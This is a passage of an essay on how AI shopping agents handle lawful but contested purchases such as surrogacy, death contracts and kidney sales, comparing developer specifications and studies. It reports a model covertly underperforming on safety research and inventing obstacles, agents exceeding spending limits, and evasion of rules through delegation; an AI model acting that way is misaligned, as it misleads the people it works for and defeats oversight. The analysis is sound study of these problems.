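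Disclosure takes little effort, so an agent should disclose any fact it finds about the deal that the principal would probably want to know. People who bought Kalshi's contract on Khamenei, for example, would have wanted to know that his death would settle it at the last price instead of at $1. Public disapproval usually isn't such a fact. Lena lives among the 70% who condemn surrogacy, but she can't learn anything about this clinic from their opinion. An employer that planned to advertise surrogacy as a staff benefit might well want the figure, because its customers' reaction could cost it money.

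A question costs more because the work stops until the principal answers. Suppose that each question costs the principal $2 in time and delay, and that a purchase they would have objected to costs them $200. If *p* is the probability that they would object, asking is worthwhile when

200*p* > 2,

which means when *p* is above 1%. But people who get many questions start approving them unread. If the principal reads only a quarter of them properly, each question prevents a quarter as many mistakes, and the threshold rises to 4%. An agent that asks about every steak therefore makes its question about a kidney less useful.

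Asking questions also protects the principal more than anyone else. If Lena answers that she won't pay for longer cover, the surrogate is no better off unless the agent insists on it or declines the task.

If the agent hands back the final step, the principal has to carry out the transaction personally. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people who reported the rolls themselves cheated far less than those who used a dial to instruct a program that reported for them. A theatre manager who has to place the order for a million contracts on the star's death may have second thoughts that didn't arise when telling the agent to "maximize profit". The experiments didn't test this arrangement, though, and confirming an order that software has already filled in may feel more like setting a dial than like reporting a roll. Handing back the final step also leaves the agent with most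 of its responsibility. An agent that found a kidney seller, bargained down the price and completed the forms has done nearly all the work, even if the principal signs. The arrangement makes most sense for irreversible steps, such as surgery, and least sense in a market where the price can move before the principal responds.

Refusing burdens the principal more than any other response, and it can leave surrogates with intermediaries who take less care of them. An agent should therefore refuse only if no milder response would prevent a serious wrong to someone, or if it is following a rule that the principal could have read beforehand.

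### What the developers' documents say

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company rebuilt the Spec on five values on October 29, 2026, because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment where their instructions don't address the situation. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". OpenAI sets the outer limits, the businesses that deploy its models direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI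 and the businesses.

OpenAI's updated Model Spec comes close to endorsing disclosure and questions as the normal response to a doubtful request. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences, and may raise them, for example before the user sends an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually choose as a choice the user has made. If the user seems unlikely to endorse the request on reflection, the model should check with them. Mowshowitz summarizes the position as warning people that they are making a mistake and then letting them make it.

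OpenAI had given its reason in March 2026. *Our approach to the model spec* argues that the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to obey only the instructions that fit its own view of what is good for society. That is a good argument against refusing transactions just because OpenAI's staff, or most of the public, dislike them. It is less convincing as a claim to stay out of morality, because a company that trains millions of agents to defer to buyers has taken a position on how much sellers' interests count.

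The Spec does make some room for sellers. Newsroom America reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. But when a contract spans two countries, an agent can't tell from this principle alone which norms are relevant. Lena's neighbours and the surrogate's, for example, have different norms about paid pregnancy.

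An older aim of the Spec is a worse guide. The October 2025 version listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals (OpenAI, 2025). An agent that declined lawful purchases for that reason would be responding to how loudly people complain. Complaints about *No Mercy* led to the removal of many other games in roughly the same way.

Separate usage policies govern what OpenAI's customers may do with its models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, states that the rules are "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations". A business therefore can't assume that a purchase is acceptable just because the policies allow it. The policies can also prohibit legal bets. The October 2025 version barred real-money gambling, so a business that wants its agents to trade event contracts should check whether the current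 version prohibits them.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should act and why, relies more on the model's judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should weigh how likely and severe a harm is, whether the people affected have consented, how vulnerable they are and how much its help adds. If a lawful activity endangers only the person asking for help, Claude should generally lean towards that person's autonomy. Claude should also act as a conscientious professional would, raising concerns but respecting the client's decision, and not harming or deceiving third parties on the client's behalf.

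Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The code requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revision is due to guide development from 2027, so the code doesn't describe how any current agent behaves.

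OpenAI's Model Spec also describes how its models should behave more than how they do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI has built to measure the gap. Tests can only measure it where the Model Spec gives a clear answer. Mowshowitz complains that several principles already settle many of the new examples, so they teach a model little about difficult cases.

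### A horse steak, an actor's death and a kidney

Three lawful requests illustrate the scope of these principles. A Californian in Paris asks for a table at a restaurant that serves horse steak. The theatre manager asks for a million contracts that pay $1 each if the theatre's 80-year-old star dies of natural causes before the run ends. An Iranian family asks for a kidney seller through the official programme at the lowest possible price.

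| Request | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Microsoft's draft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse steak | book it; no answer on whose social norms are relevant | book it | no answer beyond keeping to existing rules |
| death contracts | check with the manager; no answer on how much risk to the star is too much | weigh a small chance of a grave harm to someone who hasn't consented; no fixed answer | no answer, unless a rule bans the bet |
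| paid kidney | consider the seller's circumstances; no answer on price | don't deceive or harm the seller; no answer on price | no answer on price |

The agent should clearly comply with the request for horse steak. Even if "relevant social norms" included Californian ones, users can override the Spec's weaker defaults, and a diner does that by naming the dish. Telling the diner how Californians voted in 1998 would be lecturing. The agent has more reason to speak up if it was only told to book "somewhere traditional" for eight business guests and the restaurant it found specializes in horse. In that case, it should mention the menu before booking.

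The agent can tell the theatre manager that about 200,000 contracts would cover the theatre's loss, which the manager may not have worked out. It can then offer to buy that many and ask what the other 800,000 are for. If the manager still wants all of them, OpenAI's principles conflict. Faithfulness to intent supports placing the order, while harm minimization, as Newsroom America describes it, means considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Neither the Spec's principles nor Anthropic's list of factors specifies the probability of murder at which an agent should stop.

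An agent should decline the other 800,000. The manager works with the star every day and would profit from the star's death, which few people would find suspicious at age 80. The refusal is best based on a published rule, modelled on the Life Assurance Act 1774, that agents buy contracts on a named person's death only up to the amount the principal stands to lose. The manager could read that rule in advance, and the agent could apply it by comparing two amounts, without guessing at motives.

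Such a rule would also stop a fan from betting $20 on the death of a singer they have never met. That bet gives nobody a practical motive to kill, so the main remaining objection is to profiting from a death. Reasonable developers could allow or block the bet, and a fan who can't place it through an agent loses very little.

The agent shouldn't evade whatever rule its developer chooses. If the rule blocks the death contracts, the agent shouldn't instead buy contracts on whether the star's next tour goes ahead, or pass the order to another agent whose developer has no such rule. According to Mowshowitz, the updated Spec bars models from evading a prohibition through delegation or indirect action. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent would fail at the task rather than evade the rule.

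Before discussing money for the kidney, the agent should check what the seller knows about the risks, who will pay for later care, and whether the seller can refuse. OpenAI's Spec supports this through its concern for the people affected, and Anthropic's constitution supports it through its ban on deceiving third parties. But the agent could press an indebted seller over his repayment deadline without deceiving him, and the documents' terms are too general to show whether that counts as harming him or as bargaining well for the family.

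Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI now lets users override the Spec's principle "Control and communicate side effects", which makes this gap a little wider. If the effect of a low price on the seller counts as a side effect, the family could tell the agent to stop reporting it.

The agent should tell the family that it won't use the deadline, and that a fair price is also likely to be safer for them because a seller who feels cheated may withdraw shortly before the operation. It should then let the family and the seller sign for themselves at the foundation's office, because the operation is irreversible. If the seller can't explain the risks, or a lender is making the decision, the agent should decline to arrange that sale and offer to look for another seller.

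### Setting limits in advance

A principal can avoid many of these difficulties by giving the agent moral limits along with the budget. The most useful instructions say what to do when the agent reaches a limit, as well as where the limit lies. An observant Muslim who delegates household finances might write:

- never take a loan or buy a product that charges interest;
- ask before buying anything whose ingredients are unclear;
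- tell me if a seller offers better terms for paying late, but don't accept them.

The agent can follow all three instructions without working out what Islam teaches. "Act in accordance with my faith" would cover more situations, but it would leave the agent to choose among schools of Islamic law. Similarly, "Don't exploit anyone" would leave the agent to decide what counts as exploitation. "Don't hire a surrogate whose medical cover ends within six months of the birth" is narrower, and the agent can check it against the contract.

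People seldom think of such limits unprompted, so the business that deploys an agent could add one question to its sign-up form, asking whether there is anything lawful that the customer would not want to buy, sell or profit from. The question could give examples such as gambling, animal products and contracts on deaths. The business also has to ensure that no other setting overrides the answer. In one of the fleets that Barton and colleagues ran, the trading sliders overrode a limit written in a text box.

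A principal's limit, such as forbidding interest, rarely conflicts with the rules set by the developer and the deploying business. Those rules define the most an agent may do, and the principal's limit only narrows that range. A principal cannot widen it by telling the agent to ignore a ban on death contracts.

An agent could also infer limits from past behaviour, which saves the principal from writing them down but can lead to mistakes. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec says models should use memories and earlier conversations without generalizing too far from them or overriding the details of the current request. Someone who once turned down a horse steak may only have disliked the restaurant. If the agent has no other evidence, it should treat the refusal as a reason to ask.

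### Whether agents keep to their limits

A spending limit is the simplest limit to state and check, so an agent that breaks it may also break vaguer limits. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. They gave each buyer's agent a budget and told it to reject any deal above that amount. For each of 50 products, they set the budget at five levels, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost.

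Agents accepted prices above their budgets at rates that ranged from 0.36% of cases for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Skill at bargaining did not guarantee that an agent would stay within its budget. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall but exceeded its budget in 2.73% of cases, over seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini.

The models' budget violations all occurred at the three levels below the retail price, where the limit made a deal harder to reach. Since each level appeared equally often, Qwen2.5-7B's violation rate at those three must have averaged nearly 20%. Moral limits likewise matter only when they block something the agent is trying to achieve, so a test would reveal little if the agent could easily finish the task without crossing one.

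Even a low rate adds up. If an agent breaks a limit in 0.36% of purchases and the purchases are independent, the probability that it does so at least once in 200 is

1 − 0.9964²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.51.

That may be tolerable for a budget, since a principal can return an overpriced phone. It would not be tolerable for a kidney.

Developers have since replaced all nine models, and the bargaining was a simulation with a fixed set of prompts, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The pattern of failures is more likely to last. Weaker buyers often kept bargaining after a seller had named a final price, until they reached the researchers' limit of 30 rounds. Many buyers also revealed their budgets when sellers asked, although they had been instructed not to unless necessary, and some then accepted more than the list price. Instructions that set a limit should therefore also specify when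 the agent should walk away, and software outside the model should block any payment above the limit, as the trading software in Prediction Arena did with large positions. Such software can enforce a $500 ceiling more easily than a ban on deals that the seller doesn't understand.

A principal who explains their values at length also risks revealing how much they would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a buyer's agent shopped for headphones with a seller's agent. In one version, the buyer's instructions gave a budget between $50 and $500 and told the agent to keep it secret. In the other, the instructions mentioned no amount but described the customer, such as a graduate student for whom every dollar matters or an audiophile with an expensive home system. Another agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. The experiment included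 720 conversations, with Claude Haiku 4.5 in every role.

When the customer's true limit rose by $1, the estimate of that limit rose by 21 cents if the agent had a secret budget and by $1.00 if it had a description of the customer. The agents with descriptions disobeyed no instructions, but they revealed the limit by asking the questions such a customer would ask and hesitating over the same price gaps. Removing every mention of occupation, lifestyle and money from the conversations barely helped, since the estimate still rose by 93 cents.

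The study covered one model and one product, and it measured only what people would pay. But a couple who tell their agent about six years of failed fertility treatment, so that it understands why surrogacy matters to them, might reveal in the same way that they will accept a high fee. Short, checkable limits give a seller less information to use. The couple could leave out the history and write only the rules about the surrogate's lawyer and medical cover, but their agent would then know less about what they would want in situations the rules don't cover.

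### Whether people accept AI as a moral rule-keeper

Rules written in advance also seem to suit what people want from an AI. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deciding what is right from applying rules that others have already set, which it calls moral compliance. In its first study, 259 people read about a shoe company that had put either an AI system or an executive in charge of checking that its factories met ethical standards. Those who read about the AI were slightly more willing to buy the shoes (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale).

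The difference was larger for a bank, where people rated the company 5.24 with an AI and 4.21 with a human. People also suspected the AI less of hidden motives. Nyilasy and colleagues think this explains the preference, since an AI system earns no bonus when the company cuts corners. In a further experiment, they told some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put profit before ethics. They expected the AI's advantage to disappear, but it stayed about the same size, so the experiment supported their explanation less than they had hoped.

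Their last study compared the two roles directly by asking 302 Americans whether an AI or a human would produce the more ethical outcome, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 for applying existing labour standards and 34.5 for deciding what the standards should be. The first average is too close to 50 to show a preference, but participants clearly favoured the human for setting standards.

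These participants, mostly in the United States, were consumers judging a company's supply chain, and none had just had their own agent refuse a purchase. Someone who wants the purchase may resent a rule they would admire if it didn't affect them. Trust in an AI's lack of motives can also be misplaced. A shopping agent earns no bonus, but the business that deploys it may earn a commission on every surrogacy contract and may have designed the agent to favor such contracts.

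For a developer, the most useful result is the comparison between an AI applying a standard and an AI setting one. People were least willing to let an AI set the standard, and that is what a customer sees when an agent declines a death contract because the bet seemed distasteful on the day. If the company has published a rule against such contracts and the agent declines under it, the customer sees the agent applying a standard that people set.

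### Why a refusal should be open

An agent could also avoid a repugnant task by doing it badly. OpenAI reported something like this in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Staff had seen its GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research, without telling anyone that it was holding back. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described as safety research in one version and as research into making models more capable in the other. The model completed about 16% of the graded items in the capabilities version but only about 10% in the safety version, a drop of more than a third.

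The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI accepts that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. Its monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but the company did not find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

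Suppose a shopping agent treated surrogacy the same way and found Lena ten suitable clinics when a full effort would have found sixteen. She would have no reason to think the list was incomplete. An agent that falsely reported finding no suitable clinics would also make its honest reports of failure unreliable. If 5% of searches truly fail and the agent secretly abandons another 5%, half of its reports of failure are false. Lena can't tell whether hers is one of them, so she has to repeat the search herself whenever the agent reports finding none.

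An agent that objects to a transaction has good reasons to refuse openly rather than secretly sabotage it. Suppose a nurse asks an agent to buy contracts that pay out when a patient dies. If the agent refuses openly, the nurse can place the order by hand within minutes. If the nurse thinks the order is still pending, she may wait until the price has moved, but that delay protects the patient only until she checks the account. A secret failure also leaves the exchange and the developer with no record that anyone tried to buy the contracts. And the agent may have misread the situation. The "nurse" could be the patient's daughter, who gave up her job to care for him, depends on his pension, and is buying something close to life insurance. She can explain this only if the agent tells her that it objects.

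OpenAI's result is an imperfect guide to how agents behave when shopping. The model was writing research code for the company that made it, and partial success in that work is normal and easy to disguise, whereas a principal will notice if a contract is unsigned. Searching and bargaining are more like research than signing is, because nobody outside knows how good the result could have been. The drop was associated with ethical doubts, but that doesn't prove the doubts caused it, and one model's behaviour is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

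An agent can refuse briefly, but it should say which part of the task it won't do, whose rule it is following and what it has already done, so that the principal can carry on elsewhere, much as a lawyer who withdraws hands over the papers. Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to be open about declining and forbids it to pass off deliberately weaker work as its best, but doesn't require it to give reasons. An agent can sensibly withhold its reasons when explaining them would help somebody evade a safeguard, but naming a published ban on death contracts wouldn't do that.

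Developers can also test for openness. Lena has only one list of clinics, but a developer can run matched tasks, as OpenAI did. It could ask the same agent to find surrogacy clinics and ordinary fertility clinics in the same cities, with the same requirements and a known number of suitable clinics for each. If the agent regularly found a smaller share of the surrogacy clinics without ever giving a reason, the developer would have found a refusal that its customers could not see.
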